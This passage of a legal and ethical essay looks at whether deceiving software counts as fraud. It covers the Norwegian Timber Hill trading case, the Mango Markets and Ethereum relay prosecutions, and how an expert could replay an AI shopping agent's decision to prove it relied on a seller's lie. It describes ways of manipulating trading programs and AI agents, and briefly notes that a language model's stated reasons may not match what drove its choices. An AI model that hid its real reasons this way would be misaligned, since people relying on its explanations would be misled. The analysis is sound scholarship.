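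The view may be more useful for explaining how the program's owner was wronged. If the agent that bought the noisy refrigerator believed the planted reviews, a court could attribute that belief to the woman it was buying for, just as it would attribute a purchasing manager's belief to her employer. The woman would then have a complaint against the manufacturer even though she never saw the forum, and her complaint wouldn't depend on the agent having one.

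Judges would first have to accept that software can hold a belief. The English courts that required a human mind for deception would have refused, and UNCITRAL's description of automated systems as tools with no will of their own supports the same conclusion. Smolin and Wilder's results make it easier to defend attributing beliefs to a capable language model than to the software those courts had in mind, but they don't help a market maker argue that a program following a three-cent rule holds beliefs.

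## The view that outwitting a trading program is fair play

Some people regard outwitting a trading program as ordinary competition. If a program that follows a three-cent rule believes nothing, and its owner knows that other traders will study it, perhaps nobody has grounds to complain when one of them works out the rule. Chess players study their opponents' habits and set traps for them, and an opponent who falls into one has not been defrauded. On this view, a firm that trades by a simple rule accepts that others will trade against that rule.

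The view has some support from Norway's highest court, which on 2 May 2012 acquitted two day traders who had repeatedly pushed up a program's prices and then sold to it (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). But only three of the five judges voted to acquit, and all five agreed that the traders' conduct fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation.

### Three phases against Timber Hill

Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, who did not know each other, were day traders who used internet brokers. In late 2007 and early 2008, each noticed that somebody was always offering both to buy and to sell a few rarely traded shares, including those of the shipping company Odfjell, and moved both prices after every trade, however small. They guessed, correctly, that it was a computer. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the American firm Interactive Brokers. Information Age reported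 Larsen as saying that he had not set out to "trick the robot", whose behaviour was "fairly obvious" after a few trades.

The court divided their method into three phases. First, the trader bought a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's normal selling price. Next, he bought a few more, far fewer than the program was offering. The program withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both its buying and selling prices. He repeated these small purchases until the buying price was higher than the price he had paid for the block. Finally, he sold all the shares back to the program. In the invented example below, the program moves both prices by 0.25 kroner after every trade.

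| Phase | Trade | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Before the first trade | 100.00 | 100.50 |
| 1 | Trader buys 1,000 shares at 100.50 | 100.25 | 100.75 |
| 2 | Trader buys 10 at 100.75 | 100.50 | 101.00 |
| 2 | Trader buys 10 at 101.00 | 100.75 | 101.25 |
| 2 | Trader buys 10 at 101.25 | 101.00 | 101.50 |
| 2 | Trader buys 10 at 101.50 | 101.25 | 101.75 |
| 2 | Trader buys 10 at 101.75 | 101.50 | 102.00 |
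| 3 | Trader sells 1,000 at 101.50 | 101.25 | 101.75 |
| 3 | Trader sells 50 at 101.25 | 101.00 | 101.50 |

The trader makes 1,000 kroner before fees, all of it on the first block. He breaks even on the 50 shares from the second phase, which he bought only to raise the price of the other 1,000 shares. Without them, he would have had to sell the block at 100.25, losing 250 kroner.

The traders could also use the method in reverse, making a large sale, then several small ones to push the price down, and then buying the shares back for less. They had to act quickly, usually within minutes, and choose a share so little traded that nobody else was likely to interrupt. Sometimes the method failed and they lost money.

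Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 episodes and Larsen with 30. Veiby's gross gains were 243,000 kroner and Larsen's were 156,442, so each made an average of between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per episode. Their trades repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the Oslo stock exchange. On 14 March 2008, Odfjell's share price swung so much that the exchange's head of surveillance suspended trading in it.

### Within the ban, yet acquitted

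Oslo's district court convicted both men in October 2010, giving Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days. It also confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner from them. *Robotsaken* (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by an official of the exchange, quotes the judgment on who was misled. The court found that the traders had designed their trades to mislead Timber Hill, knowing it was a machine, and had succeeded. But it noted that the men were charged with using those trades to mislead "the market as such".

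An appeal court acquitted them a year later. It held, among other things, that a price had to stay at an artificial level for some time before the ban applied. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which rejected that reading because the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled against it in the IMC case.

Norway's ban followed the European directive then in force, which already had two tests, misleading signals and artificial prices. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, found that the traders' conduct met both tests. She observed that many speculators buy shares only because they hope to profit from a swing in the price, whereas these two traders created the swing.

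The court's experts thought a rational observer would understand what was happening, because somebody who really wanted the shares would not leave cheap ones on offer and then pay more for the next few. Webster answered that only a trained observer would notice this. Others could see that the trades came through the same broker, but not that one person had made them all, and the burst of activity might have suggested special interest in the shares. The dissenting judges accepted her analysis of the wording. The English summary by the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) attributes it only to the majority, but Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor's presentation on the case, correctly reports that all five judges agreed on it.

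They disagreed over a principle that the summary calls the "general reservation of unlawfulness". Under this principle of Norwegian criminal law, judges may decline to punish conduct that fits the words of a statute if parliament did not mean to make it criminal. One of Webster's examples was an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to hide his demand, which parliament plainly did not want to punish. Another was an admired investor who buys a share knowing that his followers will push up the price, and plans from the start to sell when they do.

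The statute itself exempted traders who had a legitimate reason and followed a practice that the regulator accepted. No regulator had accepted this practice, so Veiby and Larsen had to rely on the unwritten principle. Webster thought the main considerations were how the market regarded the conduct and whether the conduct had harmed the market or could have.

### What the judges disagreed about

Webster gave weight to the traders' openness. They had supplied no false information, and the price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its software. Larsen made the same point in a Financial Times report that AmCham Norway reproduced as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, saying that "any rational investor" could have done it "in the same open and transparent way". Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, doubted that openness was the right description. He seems right, since Webster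 also found that other traders could not tell that one person was making all the purchases. The trades were open only in that everybody could see them happen, as with most trades on an exchange.

The experts and some market participants also told the court that the market generally accepted this kind of trading. Tønder replied that it was unclear whether they were approving the practice itself or only noting how little damage it did in this case, and that their approval could not settle the matter while the regulator withheld its own. People who trade for a living have an interest in being allowed to exploit each other's software. The case was also extremely unpopular in Norway. According to the Financial Times report, traders saw the two men as Robin Hood figures, and a local journalist attributed this partly to dislike of algorithmic trading and partly to Larsen's charm, neither of which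 has much to do with whether the practice was fair.

A better argument for the traders is that they made the market more efficient. Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices irrationally after every trade, and Webster thought the traders could be said to have reacted to an inefficiency rather than manipulated anything. Tønder answered that they had exploited the flaw repeatedly until they were caught, when they should have told the regulator and asked whether they could go on.

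This seems too demanding as a rule for competitors in general. A shop that discovers its rival sets prices badly has no duty to explain the mistake, and markets improve largely because people profit from such discoveries. Tønder's answer works only if moving the price was already wrong. If it was, the later repair of the program doesn't excuse it, just as a burglar isn't excused because his victims now lock their doors.

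On harm, Webster noted that the traders were small and that prices soon returned to their earlier level. Because the traders usually bought less than the program offered, she accepted the experts' view that other participants had not taken the trades as a sign that the share was underpriced. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier finding that the activity could have misled others. Perhaps she meant that the trades were liable to mislead, which was enough to fall under the ban, but had little effect in practice.

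Tønder conceded that nobody had shown a loss to anyone except Timber Hill, but he thought actual losses would be hard to establish. He mentioned that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and that swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives. He also thought no exemption for small amounts could apply when people traded this way commercially and dozens of times. The trial court had also worried that if the practice were lawful, more people would take it up, and investors might avoid shares whose prices jumped around for no reason.

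Webster's most interesting argument was that companies program their software to gain an advantage, and may leave a flaw in place because tolerating it costs less than fixing it. A supermarket that automatically matches its rivals' prices, for instance, may know that some customers will abuse the offer but decide that it is still profitable. Webster was uneasy about using criminal law to limit how other investors could adapt to a trading pattern that a firm had programmed in advance.

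Tønder rejected the comparison between Timber Hill and a bad trader whom others may freely beat. A person who traded like the program would soon notice that he was constantly losing money, and would stop. The program could not correct itself, so the losses continued until the people responsible for it discovered the fault. This let the two men continue for months, creating artificial prices each time. For Tønder, this repeated mispricing was the central issue, and the poor programming that made it possible was irrelevant.

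He has identified a real difference between beating a person and beating a fixed rule, but it is less clear that this difference should help Timber Hill, whose employees could have checked its results every evening. A firm that uses software to avoid paying someone to watch each trade has chosen to do without the person who would have noticed. The mispricing is a stronger reason to convict because it could affect people who made no such choice, though there was little evidence that it did. Webster's argument also has a gap. She described a decision that a firm might sensibly make but did not find that Timber Hill had made it, and the firm's change to its program suggests that it had not.

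Webster reached her conclusion "with doubt", and Judges Endresen and Falkanger joined her. Judge Tjomsland sided with Tønder. A month later, Knudsen asked an audience of prosecutors whether everyone was now free to manipulate the market if the other party was a robot. In his notes, he emphasised that the outcome had depended on the particular facts and that even the majority had hesitated.

### Poker and consent

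The idea that business has its own, looser rules about deception is older than trading programs. Albert Carr made the best-known case for it in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 article in the Harvard Business Review. In a passage quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he wrote that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion". Nobody thinks worse of a poker player who bluffs a friend out of a pot, and Carr thought most bluffing in business deserved the same tolerance. He drew on a remark by the British statesman Henry Taylor that a falsehood stops being one when everybody understands that nobody expects the truth. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, calls the article a classic that many business-ethics textbooks have reprinted.

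A university outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's claims about how business works from his claims about how it ought to work. Carr believed that ordinary business practice breaks the rules of private morality, that most business people accept this, and that they could not succeed otherwise. All of these claims could be true without making the practice right. The experts in the Norwegian case gave the same sort of evidence when they told the court what traders accept.

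Carr needs something like consent to show that a common practice is also permissible. The Theology of Work Project explains that bluffing seems acceptable because people assume everyone knows the rules and knows that bluffing may occur. A poker player chooses to play, expects the others to bluff, and is allowed to bluff in return.

UNCITRAL's drafters assumed that a trading program has no will of its own, and if so, it can't consent to anything. But its owner can consent in advance, by joining an exchange and switching the program on. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned in a similar way when it held both sides to their decision to trade without a human checking each contract. Timber Hill, a professional firm that specialised in automated trading, must have known that other traders would try to predict what its program would do, and it is fair to say that it agreed to that much.

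A firm that uses a trading program doesn't necessarily agree to everything the program would let people do. Someone who joins a poker game accepts bluffing but not marked cards, and a firm that joins an exchange accepts the exchange's rules and the law, which in Norway included a ban on misleading signals. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange forbade orders that the sender did not intend to trade, so the firms whose programs Coscia tricked had agreed to trade under that rule. They knew that some people cheated, but expecting cheating is not the same as agreeing to it. Consent is a better defence where participants have agreed that whatever the software permits is allowed, which is roughly how defendants in two American cryptocurrency prosecutions have described their markets.

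Carr recognised limits too. Besides the cheat who marks cards, he described players who keep to the letter of the rules but take unfair advantage of the others, for example by getting them drunk. Tønder's objection to the comparison with a bad trader seems to apply here, because Timber Hill's program resembled the drunk player. A sober player who keeps losing can change his strategy or go home, but the program could do neither. A defender of the traders would say that the real player was the program's owner, who could think clearly and could have stopped the program at any time. This is a good reply if the owner gets a clear account of his losses, but not if his opponents keep each win small so that he won't notice.

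Poker also differs from a stock market in that a bluff costs nobody outside the game. In the example above, a saver who happens to buy ten shares during the second phase may pay 101.75 kroner for each, when she would have paid 100.50 a few minutes earlier. She had no part in the program, and Timber Hill can't consent for her. It also isn't obvious that the firm may treat a flaw in its software as a purely private cost. Falkenberg Kjøde reports that many people asked the exchange whether Timber Hill had a duty of care when it let a machine trade. Prosecutors did not charge the firm, but he raised the possibility that the exchange's rules for members applied. If they do, a firm that knowingly runs a program others can manipulate may be failing the market as well as risking its own money.

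### Exploiting a response and telling a lie

Larsen gave the Financial Times an example that is much easier to defend than the Timber Hill trades. He said the bank UBS had forgotten to set a lower limit on one of its programs, which let him buy some shares cheaply. When the bank asked him to reverse the trade, he said, he refused. By his account, he sent the program no misleading signal but accepted a price it offered, so at worst he took advantage of a mistake.

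In the Timber Hill case, he and Veiby traded to produce the mistake. Each small purchase was genuine, but together, like Coscia's orders, they gave a false impression of demand. That limits how far the traders can defend themselves by saying they gave no incorrect information. Bergþórsson, in *Can Dissemination of True Information Constitute Market Manipulation?*, points out that a true statement can mislead when the speaker leaves out something material. A series of genuine purchases can mislead in much the same way.

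Still, a genuine purchase differs from an order the trader means to cancel. The trader in the example owns more than 1,000 shares until he sells, and he loses money if somebody else sells first and brings the price down. A spoofer designs his large order to avoid that risk.

Norway's financial regulator has relied on this difference. Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision to fine a day trader, describes how he moved the price of the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore on 12 August 2024. Within 17 seconds he entered and adjusted several sell orders. Other participants responded, apparently including a program that kept undercutting him, and the lowest selling price fell from 17.96 kroner to 17.78. Three seconds later he bought, and a second after that he started cancelling his sell orders. Then he did the same in the other direction. In the first 55 minutes of the day he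 placed or changed orders 644 times, completed 33 trades on the opposite side and made 10,189 kroner. *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon* (Beichmann and Skaane, 2026), the regulator's presentation of the case to the industry, adds that on some days he entered, changed or cancelled orders up to 1,000 times.

Like Coscia, the trader said that his orders were real and that programs used the same strategy. The regulator replied that programs do move their orders as the market moves, but that this is different from placing orders without meaning to carry them out. It did not think the 2012 judgment helped him, because Veiby and Larsen had made real trades, whereas he had placed and withdrawn orders. The European rules had also become broader and more specific since then, and the regulator did not believe that the market accepted what he had done.

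A line between real trades and withdrawn orders is easy to apply, but it may not mark much of a moral difference. In the example, each purchase in the second phase costs the trader about 1,000 kroner and raises the value of a block worth 100,000, so he is paying a small sum to send a misleading signal. The regulator also does not assume that real trades are legal. In a case appealed to Norway's finance ministry (Finansdepartementet, 2025), it had taken the view that a series of small purchases of shares in the company Hynion was manipulation, and that their effect mattered more than the buyer's intention. A trader who copied Veiby and Larsen today could not safely rely on their acquittal.

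The fair-play view is weakest when a seller makes a false statement about what he is selling. Suppose a seller learns that a buyer's AI agent always raises its offer after three refusals, so he refuses three times. He has taken advantage of the agent's predictable behaviour without telling it anything false. If he invents a rival bidder instead, he has lied, although Carr might have called it a bluff, and buyers in some markets do expect such claims. But if he tells the agent that a noisy refrigerator is quiet, he can't defend the lie as part of a game the buyer agreed to play, because she sent the agent to ask about the noise expecting a true answer.

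## How to show that a program relied on a falsehood

If a buyer's agent asks how noisy a refrigerator is and gets a lie, the buyer still has to prove that the lie mattered, since the agent might have bought the refrigerator anyway because it was cheap. Fraud law treats this as a question of reliance. When the reader is a program, it helps to split the question into three: whether anyone asserted something false, whether the program read it, and whether it changed what the program did. A claim can fail on any of these, and each needs its own evidence. What a message asserts depends largely on the rules and customs of the place where it is sent. Code and logs show what the program read. Showing that the message changed anything requires working out what the program would have done otherwise.

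This is the first practical question on which the five views differ, because each requires different proof. People who think a machine can be deceived mainly need to show that the falsehood changed the program's decision. People who look to the owner must also link that change to something the owner believed or decided. People who hold the market view test the effect on the price rather than any one program's reaction. If deception requires a human mind, none of this evidence can establish deception, though it can still show what caused a loss. People who defend these tactics as fair play will say that owners are responsible for how their programs react to true messages, so the case depends on whether the message was false. The wire fraud case against Avraham Eisenberg failed on that issue.

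### A program that valued the collateral itself

Mango Markets was a platform where people traded and borrowed cryptocurrency. It ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) without anyone approving them. In October 2022 Eisenberg took about $110 million from it. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* explains how. He opened two accounts and had one buy futures on MNGO, the platform's own token, from the other, so that the buying account would gain if the price rose and the selling account would gain if it fell. He then drove the price up by buying large quantities of MNGO on other exchanges. Mango's program valued the buying account at the new price and let him borrow against the gain. Minutes later he sold his MNGO, the price crashed, and he borrowed against the gain in the selling account too.

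An example with invented figures shows why this worked. Suppose the first account profits from any rise in the price of 400 million tokens. If Eisenberg pushes the price from 4 cents to 30 cents, the account shows a profit of $104 million. The program will lend against that profit even though nobody could sell that many tokens at 30 cents.

The program read the inflated price and acted differently because of it. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian in New York vacated both commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports.

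One of the grounds was venue, which had nothing to do with machines. Prosecutors must bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place, and Eisenberg had worked from Puerto Rico. The prosecutors pointed to a contractor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped an exchange identify his trading, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who had tried to withdraw MNGO because of the false price. The judge held that neither was part of what Eisenberg did. He overturned the two commodities convictions for this reason, and according to Venable, the venue problem also counted against the wire fraud conviction.

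The other ground was that Eisenberg had told Mango nothing false. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. The judge rejected both arguments, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The platform had no terms of service and required no promise to repay, so "there was just the word 'borrow.'" It also measured the collateral's value automatically, and Eisenberg had made no claim about that value.

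The answer about collateral is right about what Eisenberg said but omits what he did. A scrap metal seller who hides a magnet under the buyer's scale also says nothing about the weight, but most people would call that cheating, and it is deception in the wide sense that includes misleading acts. The manipulation charge fits such conduct better than wire fraud does, and it failed only because prosecutors brought it in the wrong place. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the judge assessed the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the broader market, and did not excuse them just because Mango's code allowed the loans. The ruling therefore gives little reassurance to anyone who plans to rig a price that a program reads.

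Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief of December 22, 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They cited Mango's user guide, which said that borrowers must pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they had repaid. This seems their best argument, because a guide can define what a button means, as the Chicago exchange's rules defined what Vorley's orders meant. They also compared Mango's code to the software that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people controlled the code and paused it after the theft. The comparison answers the objection that only code was on the other side, but it doesn't identify a false statement. A bank's software usually works from a form that the applicant has filled in, and that form can contain one.

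No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. To restore the wire fraud conviction, prosecutors would have to win on both venue and falsity.

### Two zeros that the relay never checked

In the case against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, a program received a falsehood but ignored it. The case concerned Ethereum, a blockchain on which computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions. The order of transactions in a block can be worth a lot of money, and most validators use open-source software called MEV-Boost to leave the ordering to specialists called builders. A program called a relay stands between builder and validator. It shows the validator only a summary of the block, called a header, and releases the contents once the validator has signed. The signature is supposed to commit the validator to the block before its operator can see trades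 he could exploit.

The brothers' targets were sandwich bots. A sandwich bot looks for somebody's pending purchase, buys the same token first, lets that purchase push the price up, and sells at once. Chowdhary (2026), in *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter*, describes what happened in April 2023, and the steps were roughly these:

1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and the bots arranged to buy ahead of them.
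2. A builder put the bots' trades into a block, and the relay sent the header to a validator that the brothers ran.
3. The validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero.
4. The relay did not check those fields and handed over the contents.
5. The brothers put their own transactions in place of the bait, so the bots bought but could not sell at a profit.

In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in a dollar-linked token for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. Prosecutors put the total at about $25 million, taken in about 12 seconds.

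A jury deadlocked in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. She found that the falsified fields "had no effect on the behavior of" their recipient. The relay would have released the contents regardless of the values in those fields. The bait did change the bots' behavior, but Clarke held that the trades contained no misrepresentations and "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting ..." as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

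On the two judges' findings, no message in either case met all three conditions:

| Message | False? | Did a program read it? | Did it change what the program did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg's request to borrow | No | Yes | Yes |
| The brothers' bait transactions | No | Yes | Yes |
| The zeros in the header | Yes | No | No |

The zeros did help the scheme in another way. Flashbots, which created MEV-Boost, explained after the incident that the relay also tried to publish the signed block, but that other computers on the network rejected it because the header was invalid. With a correct header, the builder's block would probably have gone out first, and the brothers would have had little chance to replace it. So the falsehood contributed to the loss by causing other computers to correctly reject the block. That might be enough if reliance required only a causal link between a falsehood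 and a loss, but the zeros misled none of those computers, and Clarke asked about the program that received them from the validator.

### Actual effect and the power to influence

Under *Neder*, a falsehood can be material even if nobody relied on it. If a loan officer forgets to look at an applicant's false income figure, for example, the lie is still material. Chowdhary's summary of Clarke's reasoning, that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material, is therefore too broad as a general rule.

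Clarke's finding about the relay is easier to defend because, while the loan officer might have looked, the relay's code that day could not respond to those two fields. The zeros therefore did not influence the relay and could not have done so. For a program with fixed rules, the two tests often give the same answer, and a judge can apply the usual one by asking what the code did.

A falsehood can again be material without being relied on if the recipient is described more generally. A header contains these fields so that other computers can check them, and a relay that checked would have refused to hand over the contents. A prosecutor could say that zeros of this kind tend to influence relays, much as a lie in a company's accounts tends to influence investors even if one investor never opens them. The defence could reply with the definition quoted in *Neder* that depends on what the speaker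 knows about his listener, because someone who knows that a program ignores a field doesn't expect to influence it by what he writes there.

That reply oddly implies that the better a person knows which checks a program leaves out, the more freely he can lie in the unchecked fields. But he then profits more from the missing check than from the lie, so his conduct looks less like a trick and more like walking through an unlocked door. Laws on computer misuse may be a better way to deal with it. Clarke said that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it amounted to crimes that prosecutors had not charged. People who exploit code are sometimes punished. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that another Manhattan jury needed only about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering after he took more than $53 million from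 a cryptocurrency exchange.

Clarke also called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Without a rule like the Chicago exchange's ban on insincere orders, a pending transaction, including the bait, implies very little about why somebody sent it, so the bots' owners had no assurance to rely on. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory* opposed another argument for an implied falsehood, that a person who runs a validator represents that he will act as an honest one.

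However, the lack of market rules does not explain the ruling on the zeros. The relay ignored those fields because of its code, and it would have done the same on a regulated exchange. If the relay had released the contents because of the zeros, the absence of terms of use would have been a much weaker defence. No higher court will resolve this question in the brothers' case, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked.

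### An investor whose model ignored the problem

A falsehood can also reach an investor and change the price he pays without changing his decision. The federal appeals court in New York considered such a case in *GAMCO v. Vivendi* (2016). GAMCO, a fund manager, had sued Vivendi, a French media company that had hidden how close it was to running out of cash. A jury in a related class action had found Vivendi liable, so the main issue left in GAMCO's separate suit was reliance.

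GAMCO estimated what an informed buyer from the industry would pay for a whole company, which it called the private market value, and looked for shares that traded well below that value. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, found that Vivendi's shortage of cash would not have changed GAMCO's estimate much, and that GAMCO would have bought the shares even if it had known about the shortage. That broke the link between the falsehood and the purchase, so GAMCO lost the presumption of reliance. The appeal judges upheld the finding. Value investors can still start with the presumption, as *Halliburton II* had said, but a defendant can defeat it with evidence about how a particular investor makes decisions.

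One objection to the ruling is that a lie can raise the price an investor pays without changing the decision to buy. Suppose GAMCO valued a share at $100 and would buy at anything under $70. The share traded at $60, but would have traded at $55 if everyone had known the truth. GAMCO would have bought in both cases, but the lie made it pay $5 more. A supporter of the ruling can answer that reliance concerns the decision to buy, and that an investor who didn't care about the hidden fact can't say that anyone tricked him about it. This is a fair reading of the old law of deceit, but it fits less well with *Basic*, where the investor relies on the price being undistorted by lies. For a trading program the difficulty is partly practical, because a test that records only whether the program bought will miss a change in the price it paid or the amount it bought.

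The judge in *GAMCO* had to use people's testimony and past habits to decide what they would have done in circumstances that never arose. If GAMCO had left the decision to a program, an expert could have checked whether any input depended on Vivendi's cash. If none did, Vivendi would have won with little argument. Otherwise, the expert could have changed that input and rerun the program.

### Running the decision again

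An expert can test whether a program relied on a falsehood by replaying its decision. She needs the program as it stood at the time, with its settings, and a record of everything it received, in order and with exact times. She runs the program on the original record. If it doesn't repeat the original decision, something is missing and the test can't go further. If it does, she removes the falsehood, changes nothing else, runs the program again, and compares the results.

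The test is easy to apply to the market maker in the share example, because the program never raises its prices without the false order. If we applied the same test to the relay by replacing the zeros with correct values, it would still release the contents.

The right replacement for a falsehood is less obvious when an agent has asked a direct question. Suppose the seller says that a noisy refrigerator is quiet. The expert could have him decline to answer or tell the truth, and the agent may react quite differently to each. Declining seems the right comparison if the seller was free to say nothing, because the lie is then the only thing he did wrong. If the law required him to disclose the noise, the truth is a better comparison. The trial judge in *GAMCO* used the truth, asking what the fund would have done if it had known. The expert should run both comparisons, because if she reports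 only one, she makes a legal choice on the court's behalf.

### When the agent does not always decide the same way

One replay proves very little about an AI agent, because the agent may buy in one run and decline in the next on the same input. Suppose an expert runs the refrigerator agent 400 times from the point where the seller replies, 200 times with the lie and 200 times with a polite refusal to answer.

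| Seller's answer | Runs | Purchases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is quiet" (false) | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Declines to say | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The lie raises the purchase rate by 40 percentage points. To see how many purchases depend on it, imagine 100 occasions on which the agent hears the lie, and ask what it would have done on each if the seller had declined to answer. It buys on 70 of them. It would have bought on only about 30 without the lie, so even if all of those 30 are among the 70, the other 40 purchases would not have happened. The lie therefore accounts for at least 40 of every 70 purchases, or 57%:

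(0.70 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The true share could be higher, because the lie may also have put the agent off on some occasions. A suspicious agent might read "it is quiet" as a sales pitch and walk away, when it would have bought from a seller who said nothing. These are the two extremes:

| On 100 occasions, the agent | If the lie never puts it off | If the lie puts it off as often as possible |
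|---|---|---|
| buys with or without the lie | 30 | 0 |
| buys only with the lie | 40 | 70 |
| buys only without the lie | 0 | 30 |
| buys in neither case | 30 | 0 |
| Share of purchases due to the lie | 40/70 ≈ 57% | 70/70 = 100% |

Both columns fit the expert's results, and she can't learn from more runs which is closer to the truth. But a claim that a refrigerator is quiet should rarely discourage a buyer who wants a quiet one, so the share is probably not far above 57%.

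In an American civil case, the buyer has to show that reliance is more likely than not, so a minimum of 57% is enough if the figure is accurate. But with 200 runs of each kind, sampling error gives a range of about 46% to 66% for this minimum, and the lower end is below 50%. About 500 runs of each kind with the same rates would bring the whole range above 50%. Extra runs cost little, so a court should expect an expert to do more than 200 of each kind.

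Courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court wanted evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because otherwise the drug would not be the more likely cause of a given injury. The seller's lie multiplied the chance of a purchase by 2.3. Critics of this approach object that a statistic about a group is weak evidence about one patient. The objection has some merit here too. If the same seller lied to 1,000 such agents and 700 of them bought, at least 400 of the purchases depended on the lie, but the test can't identify which ones.

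Reusing the random numbers that the agent drew can repeat the original run, provided the hardware behaves the same way, but it is a much less reliable way to show what the agent would have done if the seller had answered differently. Once the seller's answer changes, the agent writes different words from there on, and the same random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. There may be no fact about whether this particular run would have ended in a purchase, only a probability that it would.

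The result also depends on what the lie is compared with. Suppose the agent buys in only 10 of 200 runs when it hears the truth, that the refrigerator is noisy. Compared with those runs, the lie accounts for at least 93% of the purchases instead of 57%.

### What can go wrong with a replay

All of these figures depend on the expert testing the same agent that made the purchase. Its developer may have updated or withdrawn the model since then, and a newer version might rely on sellers' claims more or less than the original did. A replay on a substitute shows only how a similar agent reacts, which is useful evidence if several versions react alike but nearly worthless if they don't. The buyer's instructions matter as much as the model. A claim about noise will matter more to an agent told to find "a quiet refrigerator" than to one told to find a cheap one.

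The figures also depend on the agent's surroundings staying the same. If the agent read web pages along the way, the expert needs those pages as they were. If it searches again, it will find new reviews and prices, and in some runs it may never reach the seller. The expert also has to decide how the seller would have answered any further questions from the agent, because the record doesn't contain those answers.

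Logs are the most common weak point, because a firm may keep its orders but discard the data that its program read. The European Union requires firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep time-ordered records of their orders, cancellations and quotations. These records help catch spoofers, but they show what a program sent, not what it received. An agent's explanation of its decision can fill part of the gap. But a language model's stated reasons don't always match what drove its decision, so a court should treat them as a lead to test.

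In a market, the hardest problem is that other programs react too. Suppose the market maker's program raises its prices when it detects heavy buying, and also when its rivals raise theirs. The order for 20,000 shares arrives, and every firm moves to $10.03. An expert then deletes the false order from the market maker's record and reruns the program. The record still shows the rivals at $10.03, so the program follows them, and the order seems to have made no difference even though it caused the whole movement. To get the right answer, she would have to rerun the rivals' programs as well, and their owners will not want to share them.

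A different mistake arises if two spoofers, acting separately, each place an order large enough to trigger the three-cent rise. Removing either order leaves the price at $10.03, so each trader can say that his own order changed nothing, but clearing both would be absurd. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, judges in tort cases usually hold both fire-setters responsible. An expert can treat the spoofers similarly by removing both orders at once, as well as each one separately.

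Investors who rely on the market price can avoid some of this difficulty, because they need to show that the falsehood affected the price, not that it affected any program. Economists estimate the effect by comparing how a share moved after an announcement with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market that day. This can be done without seeing anyone's code, but it works badly for an order that lasted a few milliseconds.

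### What evidence would settle a dispute

For the refrigerator, the buyer would want the seller's exact words, the marketplace's terms, and a log showing that the agent had received the seller's words before it paid. She would also want the model's version number, her own instructions to the agent, and several hundred test runs for each of three cases, in which the seller lies, declines to answer or tells the truth. She would want both sides to agree on the test procedure in advance, because otherwise one side could greatly change the result by choosing the wording of the replacement message or by quietly repeating the test until it came out well. If the agent buys at the same rate in all three cases, her claim fails because she has not shown reliance.

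The seller has fewer records, and he can't run an agent he doesn't own. It would be unfair to make him disprove reliance without access to the agent, a worry Bathaee raised about opaque software. A sensible rule would require the buyer to produce the agent and the logs, or explain why she can't, and let the seller's expert run his own tests. If a party fails to keep electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, American courts can already order measures to cure the harm to the other side, but they may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to keep records generally starts when a party can foresee a lawsuit, so a buyer who discovers the noise only when the refrigerator arrives may find that her agent's logs are already gone.

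## Who is harmed when a machine is misled

Even if the logs survive and prove that the lie changed what the agent did, the buyer may have lost nothing. Suppose the agent would otherwise have bought a different refrigerator that was just as noisy and cost the same. The agent's reliance on the lie could have harmed the buyer, but she would have had the same bill and the same noise anyway.

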